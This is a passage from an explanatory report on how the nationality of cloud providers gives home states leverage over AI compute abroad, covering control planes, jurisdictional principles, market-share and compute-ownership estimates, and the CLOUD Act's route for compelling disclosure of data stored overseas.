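# Cloud providers as instruments of state power: why the nationality of AI infrastructure matters as well as its location

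## What a cloud provider is, and what gives it a nationality

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computers over the internet. Its customers include ministries, banks, hospitals and the developers of AI models. They use processors and storage in the provider's data centres and pay by usage, much as they do for electricity. A handful of companies do most of this business worldwide. The largest are American, a few of the next largest are Chinese, and both groups run data centres in many foreign countries.

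Two governments therefore have an interest in the same machines. The host state, where the data centre stands, can act on them directly through its police, courts and power grid. The home state, where the provider has its headquarters, has authority over the company and may have authority over the machines through it. Researchers in law, politics and AI policy disagree about how far a home state can use its authority over the company to read data, cut off customers or decide who may rent advanced chips. AI has made this question more important because training and running large models takes more specialised hardware than most organisations, and most countries, own.

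### Renting a computer

*Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) describes cloud computing as moving computation and storage from organisations' own servers to very large data centres that one provider owns and many organisations share. Sharing saves money on equipment, staff and energy. In the most basic version, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processors, storage and networks by the hour and installs its own software on them. Companies that offer this from a worldwide network of very large sites are called hyperscale providers, or hyperscalers, because a customer can "scale up" its use at short notice. They also link their sites with private fibre-optic cables, many of them undersea.

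The scarce cloud resource for AI is the accelerator, a chip built for the calculations that AI needs, such as Nvidia's data-centre processors. AI compute is the capacity of these chips to train and run models. The market-research firm Gartner (2026) expects customers to spend $42 billion on rented infrastructure of this kind in 2026, nearly double the year before, and $66 billion in 2027.

A customer normally picks a region, which is a cluster of connected data centres that the provider sells as one location. Amazon Web Services (AWS) builds each region from several physically separate zones, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others working. A nearby region responds faster and may also satisfy the law. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that organisations often keep their most important data and workloads in their own territory, either out of company policy or because governments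 require it. A German firm that picks the Frankfurt region can fairly say that its computing happens in Germany, although much of the administration happens elsewhere.

### Who administers the machines

Engineers divide a cloud service into two parts. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* defines the data plane as the part that does the service's work, such as running a rented machine or reading and writing data on a disk. The control plane is the software that creates, changes, lists and deletes those machines and disks. When a customer asks for a new virtual machine (a computer defined in software that occupies part of a physical one), the control plane must find a physical host with spare capacity, connect the new machine to a network, prepare its disk, issue its credentials and apply its security rules before the data plane can run it.

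Permissions follow the same pattern. AWS checks every operation against a service called Identity and Access Management. For all commercial regions, that service has a single control plane in northern Virginia, which holds the master record of who may do what. Each region uses a read-only copy of the record to approve or refuse requests locally. When a hospital in Milan withdraws a former employee's access, it changes the record in Virginia, and the change is then copied to Milan. AWS's *Global services* lists several other functions based there, including the management of customer accounts and internet domain names. Creating a storage folder in a distant region also involves Virginia, because AWS has to check that nobody else has taken the name.

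The local copies limit the damage when a link breaks. In a region that has lost contact with Virginia, machines usually keep running, long-term access keys work indefinitely, and customers can obtain new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours. But customers may be unable to add or remove users or change permissions. A severed cable would therefore not switch off a European region, at least not immediately. However, the regional copies reproduce whatever the master record contains, so a deliberate change made in Virginia, such as removing a customer's permissions, spreads to every region through the system's normal operation.

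Cloud regions don't technically need to share a control plane. AWS runs separate control planes for its Chinese and US government regions. In Computing's *AWS outage exposes critical cloud vulnerabilities and raises sovereignty concerns*, Roy Illsley, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, names the company's European Sovereign Cloud as another exception to the shared control plane.

*‘The reality is it’s all very concentrated’* (Riddle and O'Brien, 2025) reported that a massive internet outage in October 2025 began with errors at Amazon's data centres in Virginia. ISPreview (2025) reported that traffic from the region fell by up to 68%, and listed the British tax authority, Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland among the affected services. Mark Boost, who runs a rival cloud company in London, asked in Computer Weekly why so many critical British institutions depended on a data centre on the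 American east coast. He has a commercial interest in the question, but it is a fair one. The outage is evidence of that dependence, but it was an accident, and it leaves open whether a government could cause one on purpose.

A customer that owns its hardware can still depend on the cloud provider. Microsoft's Azure Local is cloud software that runs on machines at the customer's own premises, but a standard installation must contact Microsoft's cloud at least once every 30 days. If it does not, existing virtual machines keep running, but the system enters a reduced mode. Microsoft's *Azure Stack HCI FAQ*, written for an earlier version of the product, explains that the licence comes from the cloud and has expired, so the customer cannot create new virtual machines until it is renewed. For one add-on, which manages applications in clusters, Microsoft warns that a cluster out of contact for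 more than 30 days may stop functioning altogether because its security certificates expire. Microsoft also has an edition for disconnected use, but while it was in preview, customers had to apply for it and Microsoft could reject them.

The provider also handles updates and repairs. Amazon's engineers update the permissions service without customers noticing, which is convenient but means that customers run whatever the provider installs. When something breaks deep in the provider's own software, usually only the provider's staff can fix it, and they may be in a different country from the machine. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (Ruohonen, Stark and colleagues, 2026) argues that the physical site need not matter very much to a cloud customer. It draws on a newer idea of sovereignty that depends on who can administer, access and recover a service. Because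 companies do this work through their staff, the nationality of the company becomes relevant.

### Deciding what country a company belongs to

Under the traditional legal rule, a company has the nationality of the country under whose law it is incorporated. The International Court of Justice followed this rule in the 1970 Barcelona Traction case, which concerned a power company that was incorporated in Canada, operated in Spain and had mostly Belgian shareholders. The court held that Canada, not Belgium, had the right to bring a claim on the company's behalf.

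Other tests of a provider's nationality look beyond where it is registered. They consider where the company and its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) have their headquarters, who holds the shares, and the citizenship of staff with access to the systems. These tests mostly give the same answer for Amazon, Microsoft or Google, but they point to different countries for Tencent, one of the big Chinese providers. Its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands and headquartered in Shenzhen, and its largest shareholder has long been Naspers, a South African group that holds the stake through a Dutch subsidiary. Hardly anyone concludes that Tencent answers to the Cayman Islands, since its managers, its engineers and most of its revenue are in China, within reach of Chinese officials. This suggests why headquarters is often a better guide than registration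 or shareholding to which state can influence a company.

The tests of nationality matter most in practice for subsidiaries. Amazon set up German companies to run its European Sovereign Cloud, put the first data centres in the state of Brandenburg, and promised to staff it with people who live in the EU. The service is European by incorporation, location and staff, but American by ultimate parent, since Amazon in Seattle owns the German companies. A lawyer who looks only at the subsidiary and one who looks at the whole group will reach opposite conclusions about its nationality without either being mistaken.

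Governments pick the test of nationality that suits their purpose, and researchers have to choose one too. Under American export rules for advanced chips, officials look at the headquarters of the buyer and of its ultimate parent, so a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued data centre projects outside the United States and assigned each operator to the country of its headquarters. It counted a company as an operator only if it ran the site or provided the cloud service, which left out firms that had only lent money or supplied hardware. This rule is sensible for estimating which government could give an operator orders, but would be poor for working out who profits.

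Here, a provider's nationality means the home state it answers to, judged by its incorporation, headquarters, ultimate parent and ownership together. When these indicate different states, that is worth stating as a fact about the provider.

### A claim of authority and the means to enforce it

Nationality matters legally because international law recognises more than one ground on which a state may claim authority. Richardson and colleagues describe the two that matter most for data centres. The host state can rely on the territorial principle, which gives a state jurisdiction over conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. The operator's home state can rely on the nationality principle, which gives a state jurisdiction over its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues therefore call the operator a jurisdictional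 hook, meaning a legal basis for reaching something that would otherwise lie outside the state's authority. The best-known law to use this hook is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which deals with access to data that American providers hold abroad.

A server's host state, its operator's home state and the country whose citizens' data is stored on it may all claim authority over it. Richardson and colleagues note that claiming authority does not amount to having control. Whether a government can obtain the data or stop the computing depends on its power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the states.

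A state may make rules for its nationals abroad, but it may not send its police into another country without permission. This seriously limits its ability to enforce orders against most kinds of property abroad. An American court cannot send marshals to empty a warehouse in Lyon. It can, however, order a cloud provider's staff in Seattle or Redmond to act, on pain of fines or prison, and if they can administer a machine in France through the control plane, nobody has to cross a border. The host state's officials can enter the building, seize the equipment and arrest the local staff, but they may have no way to operate the service without the provider's software.

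Ruohonen and colleagues have tried to put this kind of exposure into a formula. They take the share of a system's components that run on a given cloud (α), the difficulty of leaving that cloud (β, from 0 to 1) and the extent to which foreign law applies over EU law (ζ, also from 0 to 1), and multiply them:

σ = α × β × ζ

For the large American providers in Europe, they suggest a β above 0.9 because customers rarely manage to leave. A ministry with half its components on such a cloud and full exposure to foreign law (ζ = 1) would score at least 0.5 × 0.9 × 1, or 0.45. These values are judgements rather than measurements, so the score is useful for little beyond comparing options. The equation does not include the data centre's location, so moving the servers from Virginia to Frankfurt lowers the score only if it lowers ζ, which may change little if the same company remains in charge.

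### Hubs, and the states that hold them

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 paper by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, gives the most influential explanation of why a provider's nationality matters to governments. In a global network of banks, cables or websites, newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, because that is where the customers, the experience and the low costs are. After some years a few hubs carry most of the traffic, and bypassing them would be very expensive for everyone else. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency and profit, but unintentionally made them useful to states as well.

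Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use its authority over a network hub. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few watchers can observe everyone, is the state's ability to collect information that passes through the hub. The chokepoint effect is its ability to deny others the use of the hub or penalise them for using it. Both require physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let the state give the necessary orders. Many states lack the jurisdiction. Some that have it lack the institutions, because their laws forbid the surveillance or because no agency has the power to order a cut-off.

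Farrell and Newman chose their two main cases to differ on that second condition. One is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. It linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could use SWIFT both to watch others and to exclude them. The other case is the internet, where Farrell and Newman argued that Washington could collect information even without its allies' consent but had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off. They called their study a plausibility probe, which seems a fair description given that it rests mainly on two cases.

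Their partly negative conclusion about the internet may not apply to rented computing. Six years later, Lehdonvirta and colleagues argued that both the American and Chinese governments could deny cloud services to organisations under sanctions. Visitors can often reach a website by another route, but a customer whose cloud provider has closed its account loses access to the computers it was renting.

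Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose earlier work on interdependence Farrell and Newman were answering, expected less trouble. They argued that dependence usually runs both ways, that networks have many hubs, and that imbalances shrink as others fill the gaps. The first point has some force in cloud computing, since American providers earn a good deal abroad and would lose that revenue if foreign customers became afraid to use them. The growth of Chinese providers gives some support to the claim that networks have many hubs. But as long as switching is slow and costly, customers cannot make much use of the alternatives at short notice.

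Farrell and Newman wrote mostly about hubs in particular places. Gjesvik (2022), in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, noticed that a network can also centralise around owners. Submarine cables carry nearly all internet traffic between continents, and Gjesvik compared two waves of cable building across the Atlantic. In the first, around 2000, groups of telephone companies laid the cables. One cable, TAT-14, had 48 owners, many wholly or partly state-owned. Although ownership was spread out, the cables came ashore at the same few places, such as Porthcurno in Cornwall, and South America's traffic with Europe passed through the United States. This gave leverage to whoever governed the landing sites. One interviewee recalled a project where the builders had to look away for two or three months after the cable was finished while others installed equipment.

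Cable building then stopped for more than a decade. When it resumed, companies such as Google and Facebook were paying for it, to connect their own data centres. New cables landed in France, Spain, Portugal and the Nordic countries, and some linked South America directly to Europe and Africa. The network now looks less centralised geographically but more centralised in its ownership. Gjesvik calls the older pattern territorial centralisation and the newer one corporate centralisation.

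Lehdonvirta and colleagues apply this distinction to the cloud and argue that if the hubs are now companies, the companies' home states hold the hubs. This is the main theoretical reason to think that an operator's nationality can matter more than the location of its data centres. A country that attracts a foreign-owned data centre gains a small hub of its own if the network is centralised by place, but if the network is centralised by ownership, the data centre extends another country's hub.

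Gjesvik himself, however, found that corporate centralisation had strengthened the companies against governments, including their own. The new owners are rich, they can route around states that demand too much, they encrypt their traffic and publish reports on official requests, and they lack the old telephone companies' habit of quiet cooperation. Laws that reach into other countries also provoke more resistance than inspections at a landing site. His evidence includes 28 interviews with industry insiders, independent experts and officials, and people in the industry have some reason to stress its independence. The argument from mobility is also weaker against a home state than against a host, because Google can lay its next cable to a different country far more easily than it can stop being American. Still, he has identified the weak point in the theory, which is that a home state's power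 over foreign data centres depends on a company that may not cooperate.

### Who the providers are

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports figures from Synergy Research Group, an industry tracker, that indicate which states now hold the hubs. Customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. The table compares Synergy's market shares with an older count by Gartner (2025), which covers only IaaS.

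| Provider | Headquarters | Cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | IaaS only, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Seattle, US | 26% | 37.7% |
| Microsoft | Redmond, US | 19% | 23.9% |
| Google | Mountain View, US | 16% | 9.0% |
| Oracle | Austin, US | 4% | not listed separately |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou, China | 4% | 7.2% |
| Huawei | Shenzhen, China | about 1% | 4.1% |
| Tencent | Shenzhen, China | about 1% | not listed separately |

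The top three hold 61% on the first measure and about 71% on the second. Their share on the first measure is down from 63% a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*, but the companies gaining share include other American firms such as SpaceX (3%, after it bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI), Anthropic and CoreWeave (2% each). Adding these three, Oracle and the software company Salesforce brings the American total to at least 74%.

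Chinese providers look larger in counts limited to IaaS than in Synergy's, which also includes ready-made software platforms and privately hosted clouds. Even so, Lehdonvirta and colleagues seem to overstate the share of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent when they give them "much of the remaining 30%" of the IaaS market, since Alibaba and Huawei together had 11.3% in Gartner's count. Chinese providers' share also varies strongly by region. Alibaba Cloud cites Gartner figures that rank it as the largest IaaS provider in Asia-Pacific in 2025, with 22.5% of revenue. According to Context.ph's *Alibaba Cloud leads Asia Pacific cloud market, report says*, it ranked first in mainland China and Hong Kong, second in Malaysia and Indonesia, and third in Singapore.

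## How much of the world's AI compute is run by foreign companies

Global market shares for cloud computing don't show who runs the machines in a particular country. Measuring that requires three facts about every data centre: which state hosts it, which state its operator answers to, and how much AI computing it can do. Nobody publishes all three for the whole world, and the big providers treat their AI computing capacity as confidential. Researchers have instead counted cloud regions, added up announced investments and traced chip sales. Their estimates of the share of the world's AI compute that foreign companies run range from about a tenth to more than 60%, depending on the method.

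### A full count in miniature

The table uses made-up numbers to show what researchers could do with complete data. It assumes a world of four countries, Arvia, Belmark, Corland and Delmar, in which all accelerators are equally powerful. Each row gives the number of accelerators in one host state, in thousands, broken down by the home state of the company that runs them.

| Host state | Operator from Arvia | Operator from Belmark | Operator from Corland | Operator from Delmar | Total hosted |
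|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvia | 480 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 500 |
| Belmark | 40 | 160 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Corland | 210 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 300 |
| Delmar | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| Total operated | 760 | 220 | 30 | 90 | 1,100 |

The foreign-run share of a country's compute is everything on its territory except what its own companies run:

foreign-run share = 1 − (compute run by domestic companies ÷ all compute in the country)

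Foreign companies run 1 − 30/300, or 90%, of the AI compute in Corland. Corland hosts more AI compute than any country except Arvia, but its companies run only 30,000 accelerators anywhere, so it falls from second place to last when compute is counted by operator. Belmark and Delmar each move up a place without gaining any chips.

The table also shows how much compute each state has some legal claim to, either as host or as home state. Arvia hosts 500,000 accelerators and its companies run 760,000, but 480,000 are in both groups, so it has a claim to 500,000 + 760,000 − 480,000 = 780,000, or 71% of the world's supply. The same calculation gives 260,000 for Belmark, 300,000 for Corland and 120,000 for Delmar. The four claims add up to 1,460,000, which is 360,000 more than the world's supply. The excess arises because foreign companies run 360,000 accelerators, about a third of the supply,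 and each of these is counted twice, once for its host state and once for the company's home state.

The measured share also depends on the unit counted. If the Arvian, Belmark and Corland companies each had one cloud region in Corland, a researcher who counted regions would put the foreign-run share at two-thirds instead of 90%, because the small domestic site would count as much as the huge Arvian one. Most real counts have a similar problem.

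### The first map, by location

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) presents the first worldwide map of rented AI compute. It uses information collected in October 2023 from the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. It lists each provider's cloud regions and which of Nvidia's main graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of accelerator) customers could rent there. Of the 187 regions in 39 countries, 101 regions in 30 countries had GPUs.

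They then sorted countries by the quality of the chips. The "Compute North" had chips suitable for training AI models, the "Compute South" had older ones more useful for running finished models, and the "Compute Desert" had no rented AI compute at all. There were 17 countries and territories in the North and 13 in the South. China had more regions with GPUs than the United States, 27 to 22, but none with the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time. Eight American regions offered the H100, and the only other region in the world that did was in the Netherlands.

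Lehdonvirta and colleagues grouped the regions by territory because states can enforce their rules more easily at home than abroad, which is a reasonable argument for starting with location. However, all six providers were American or Chinese, so a foreign company ran every region they recorded outside those two countries, except in Hong Kong, which they mapped separately from mainland China. France, Germany, Japan and South Korea all belonged to the Compute North because of machines that American or Chinese companies operated. By the formula above, the foreign-run share of these four countries' mapped compute was 100%, partly because the choice of providers meant a French-owned cloud could not have appeared on the map.

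The map also treated a region with a few dozen GPUs as equal to one with tens of thousands. The researchers interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud providers, but none would or could give the number of chips per region. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere. For practical reasons, the count also left out Google's own accelerators. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has since adopted the method for its own statistics. *The geography of AI compute*, its summary of the approach, acknowledges that the method can show whether a type of chip is available in a place, but not how many there are.

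### Adding the operator and the chipmaker

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a later and larger census by the same three researchers, takes account of nationality. It examines how much AI compute each country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that sell the accelerators. It adds three European providers, OVHcloud, Hetzner and Exoscale, to the original six. The nine have about 70% of the global market.

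According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the census records 225 cloud regions, 132 of which have accelerators. The 132 are in 33 countries, 24 with hardware suitable for training and nine with hardware only for running finished models. Brazil is the only host in South America, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. The 2023 map also showed one GPU region each in Argentina, Chile and Peru, and five more in China than the new census does. This is probably more because the two used different lists of chips than because machines were removed, so comparing the counts would give a poor idea of the trend.

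The journalists Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur (2025) obtained the figures by operator for a New York Times article that the NZ Herald also published. The table combines them with the figures by location.

| | Accelerator regions hosted | Accelerator regions run by its companies | Of these, abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 | 63 |
| China | 22 | 39 | 19 |
| Europe | 27 (EU only) | 6 | not reported |
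| Everywhere else | 57 (including non-EU Europe) | 0 | 0 |

The EU has slightly more accelerator regions than the United States, but American companies run more than fourteen times as many as European companies do. American and Chinese companies together run 82 regions outside their home countries, so foreign companies run at least 62% of the world's accelerator regions.

American companies run 24 of the 26 accelerator regions in the United States, and Chinese companies run 20 of the 22 in China. Assuming that both sets of figures treat Hong Kong the same way, almost all foreign-run regions are therefore outside both countries. The rest of the world hosts 84 accelerator regions. A rough estimate by subtraction is that American companies run 61 to 63 of these, or about three-quarters, Chinese companies run 17 to 19, and European providers run the rest.

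Hawkins and colleagues reserve the highest level of compute sovereignty for countries where domestically owned providers operate data centres at home. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries meet this standard. They note that this is partly because they looked only at large providers, and smaller local ones may add a good deal to their home markets. Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, planned to open one of Africa's most advanced data centres in 2025, the first of five. The census would exclude its machines however many it installed. The true foreign-run share in third countries is therefore lower than the census implies, although it is hard to say by how much.

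Even fewer countries are independent on the third question, which concerns chips. Most of the accelerators in the census come from Nvidia, and Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* reports that only the United States and China have domestic suppliers and that American chipmakers account for over 95% of the world's accelerators. Sixteen of the 19 Chinese-run regions abroad use Nvidia chips, which the operators could buy before American restrictions took effect. A Chinese-run region in a third country may thus involve three governments: the host's, the operator's in Beijing and the chipmaker's in Washington. Washington's leverage through the chips is strongest before the sale, whereas an operator's home state can still give the company orders years after the chips arrive.

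This does not describe the large majority of countries, which have no accelerator regions. Their organisations rent from abroad, so the state hosting the data centre and the provider's home state are both foreign, and often the same country. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages, rents computing from outside Africa. Its staff fit their work into the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and the connection is faster. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. The foreign-run share of a country's compute does not include customers like Qhala, because it measures only domestic compute and their country has none.

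### Weighing data centres by money

A count weighted by size better shows how much foreign companies control. Richardson and colleagues attempted one for 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where it found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They recorded 26 variables for each project from news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and checked every entry by hand.

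Most projects do not publish their numbers of chips, but many announce their cost. Richardson and colleagues therefore estimated computing power from investment. They assumed the two are proportional, so a $2 billion data centre counts as twice the size of a $1 billion one. The projects add up to $360 billion. Their results by operator follow, with percentages rounded.

| Operator | All projects | Investment in all projects | AI projects | Investment in AI projects |
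|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| – of which outside China | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Domestic, in countries other than China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for almost half of the money. On these figures, their average project costs about four times as much as the average for all other projects. Some of that gap may come from reporting, since a hyperscaler opening a new region usually announces a large round sum, while projects with no published cost are counted but add nothing to the investment total. It is still plausible that American-run projects cost more on average, because the typical one is a large commercial site, while many of the others are university supercomputers or small government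 facilities.

Using investment as a stand-in for capacity causes other errors. Large buyers get discounts, construction wages differ between countries, and a dollar spent on storage for tax records buys no AI compute. A dollar also bought far less computing in 2012 than in 2024. Some of the projects existed only as plans, and 12% had run into serious setbacks such as delays or cancellation (30% in Malaysia and 36% in Russia). Even so, investment is a better guide to who runs most of the capacity than a count that treats all buildings as equal, because companies buy steel and cooling equipment in proportion to the chips they install.

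A bigger problem is that the researchers could not find out who ran 53% of the projects, partly because planned data centres often have no announced operator. These projects are mostly small and make up only 36% of investment, but the American share could still be anywhere from 48%, if American companies run none of them, to 84%, if they run all of them. Among projects with a known operator, the share is 75%. The overall share would be the same if the unknown projects resembled the known ones, but there is some reason to doubt that they do, since journalists almost always mention Microsoft or Amazon when one of them is involved.

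Richardson and colleagues conclude that foreign companies operate about 53% of the investment, adding the American 48% to the Chinese 5%. This seems slightly too high, because about four of the five Chinese percentage points are for data centres inside China, where a Chinese operator is domestic. Counting those as domestic, foreign companies run about 49%, domestic ones about 15%, and 36% remains unknown. The correction barely changes the American role, but it leaves Chinese companies operating only about 1% of the investment abroad.

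The dataset also shows which countries depend on American companies and which on Chinese ones. In 26 countries, it records investment by American companies but none by Chinese ones. American companies were common in the Americas, Europe and parts of the Middle East. Only Chinese companies had recorded investment in eight countries, mostly in Africa and South Asia, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia were the only countries with investment from both. American companies had the larger share in each of these except Namibia, where the shares were equal. State-backed loans, diplomacy and export rules influence which group a country falls into.

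The list of five is surely too short, because it leaves out Singapore and Malaysia, where Amazon, Google, Alibaba and ByteDance (the Chinese owner of TikTok) have all been building and where Alibaba already has a substantial part of the market. The census and the dataset also differ on China's role abroad. In the census, Chinese companies run about a fifth of the accelerator regions in third countries, while in the dataset, Chinese-run projects make up only 1% of the investment outside the United States. The first figure is probably too high, because counting regions gives small sites as much weight as large ones. The second is probably too low, because English-language searches for "sovereign" projects are likely to miss commercial Chinese ones. Richardson and colleagues expect that they have underestimated Chinese operators because so little information is public.

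### Who owns the chips

The newest figures are based on chips rather than buildings. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, presents estimates of which companies own the leading AI chips sold since 2022. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, mainly from the manufacturers' revenue. It then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Nvidia, for example, has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' figures to split that half among the hyperscalers.

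Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on how many simple calculations each can do per second at its peak. Google's seventh-generation accelerator can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance depends on the task, but H100-equivalents are a much better unit for measuring compute than cloud regions.

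According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had roughly a quarter of the total, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and most of that came from chips it designed itself. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

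The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview of the group's research, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If Google's 5 million are a quarter of the world's supply, the world total is about 20 million, so the median estimate would add about three percentage points to China's share and the top of the range about eight. Even at the top of the range, all Chinese companies combined would have about half as much compute as Google. Neither estimate includes compute that Chinese customers rent from foreign cloud providers, which Epoch AI notes American rules generally allow. That compute counts toward the share of the provider's home country.

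Owning a chip is close to, but not the same as, running it as a cloud provider. Meta has no cloud business, and Microsoft rents some of its capacity from smaller companies and then rents it out again. Some data centres are partly owned by outside investors. But when OpenAI trains a model on Oracle's machines, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns those machines to Oracle, which is the right choice for studying the provider's home state. Epoch AI estimates how much AI developers use separately, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

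These estimates will soon be out of date. The combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that pace held through 2026, the chips sold that year have more combined computing power than all those sold before it.

Epoch AI's ownership data don't cover location. It estimated that separately in October 2026, using customs records and domestic production figures, and found that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Other companies also own chips in the United States, and the five American companies that own 71% of the compute have many data centres abroad, so the similar percentages don't show that American companies keep all their chips at home. Epoch AI has estimated the equivalent of the invented table's row and column totals, but not its cells, which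 show how much compute each group of owners has in each place.

The United States hosts 20% of the accelerator regions in the census but 72% of the compute, according to the customs figures. Third countries host 64% of the regions but only about 18% of the compute. Nearly all foreign-run regions are in third countries, so the census finding that foreign companies run at least 62% of regions cannot be a good estimate of their share of compute.

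Applying the investment figures to the 18% gives a rough estimate of that share. American companies run at least 56% of AI investment outside the United States, and 81% if they also run every project without a known operator. The dataset contains almost no AI investment by Chinese operators, so it mostly covers third countries. Multiplying 18% by 56% and by 81% suggests that about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute is in third countries and run by foreign companies. Foreign companies also run an unknown but probably small amount in the United States and China. The calculation mixes data on chips and dollars, and data from 2026 and 2024, so the range could easily be off by several percentage points.

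It also changes the estimate of how far American authority could extend. Richardson and colleagues started from Synergy Research Group's figure that 54% of the world's data centre capacity was in the United States, and added the American-run part of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

For AI data centres, the paper uses 56% instead of 48% and puts the American share at 80%. The weak step is applying that percentage to all of the 46% of capacity outside the United States, which includes China. The paper's data cover little of China, so the formula in effect assigns American companies about half of the capacity there. If we use Epoch AI's figures and assume that American companies run nothing in China, the American share of AI capacity is 0.72 + (0.18 × 0.56), or 82%.

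The total is nearly the same, but its make-up is very different. In the older calculation for AI, counting compute that American companies run abroad added 26 percentage points to the share located in the United States. In the newer one it adds only 10, because so much of the world's AI compute is already on American soil. These foreign data centres are therefore a fairly small addition for the United States, but they provide most of the AI compute in the countries that host them.

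## Reading data held abroad: how home states compel disclosure

A home state can compel its cloud providers to hand over data they store abroad. American prosecutors do this with warrants and subpoenas, and American intelligence agencies have a separate, secret procedure. Chinese law may let the government make similar demands of Chinese providers, although lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches.

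### The emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account that investigators had linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which it stored in Dublin. The warrant relied on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governs how American officials obtain data from communications and computing companies. That law did not explicitly deal with data held abroad, as the legal news site JD Supra notes.

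The two sides disagreed about where the search would take place. Microsoft argued that copying emails from an Irish server was a search in Ireland, where an American warrant has no force. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States and would disclose them there. Two judges in New York sided with the government, but a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016.

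The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but less than a month later Congress settled the question by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. According to Inside Privacy's *Department of Justice Releases White Paper on CLOUD Act*, the first part of the act makes orders cover any data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. The second part lets the United States sign agreements that allow each country's investigators to request data directly from the other's companies.

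The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) presents the act as a help to foreign police, who had found the usual treaty process too slow. Successful requests under that process, in which one government asks another to collect evidence, take ten months on average, according to *United States and United Kingdom Sign the First Bilateral Agreement*. The department also maintains that the act gave American investigators no new authority and only restored the practice from before 2016. This is a reasonable description of the practice, but the only appeals court to rule on it had found it unlawful.

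### How a warrant reaches a server in France

Suppose a prosecutor in Virginia suspects a manager at a French engineering firm of bribing an American official. The firm keeps its email and files in an American provider's Paris region. To get the contents, the prosecutor needs a warrant from a judge, who must find, based on sworn facts, probable cause to expect evidence of a crime in the account. A subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, is enough to get the customer's name and billing details. The CLOUD Act does not restrict American investigators to serious crimes, although Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, has told French deputies that warrants for content concern serious crimes such as terrorism. That limit applies only to foreign governments that make requests under the act's agreements.

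The prosecutor then serves the warrant on the provider in the United States, usually through an online portal. The French firm and the French government receive nothing. The provider's lawyers check the warrant, and its staff copy the data.

The provider must comply only if the data is in its "possession, custody, or control", a standard American courts also use in civil lawsuits. Possession and custody mean holding the data. Control also covers data the company has a legal right to obtain and, in some courts, data it could obtain in practice. If engineers in Seattle can log in to the company's servers in Paris, it almost certainly has control. If only a French subsidiary's staff can log in, practical ability is harder to prove, but a parent that owns the subsidiary and appoints its managers may still have a legal right to the data. Whether sovereign clouds run by American-owned subsidiaries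 are protected from disclosure orders depends on this question, which is largely untested.

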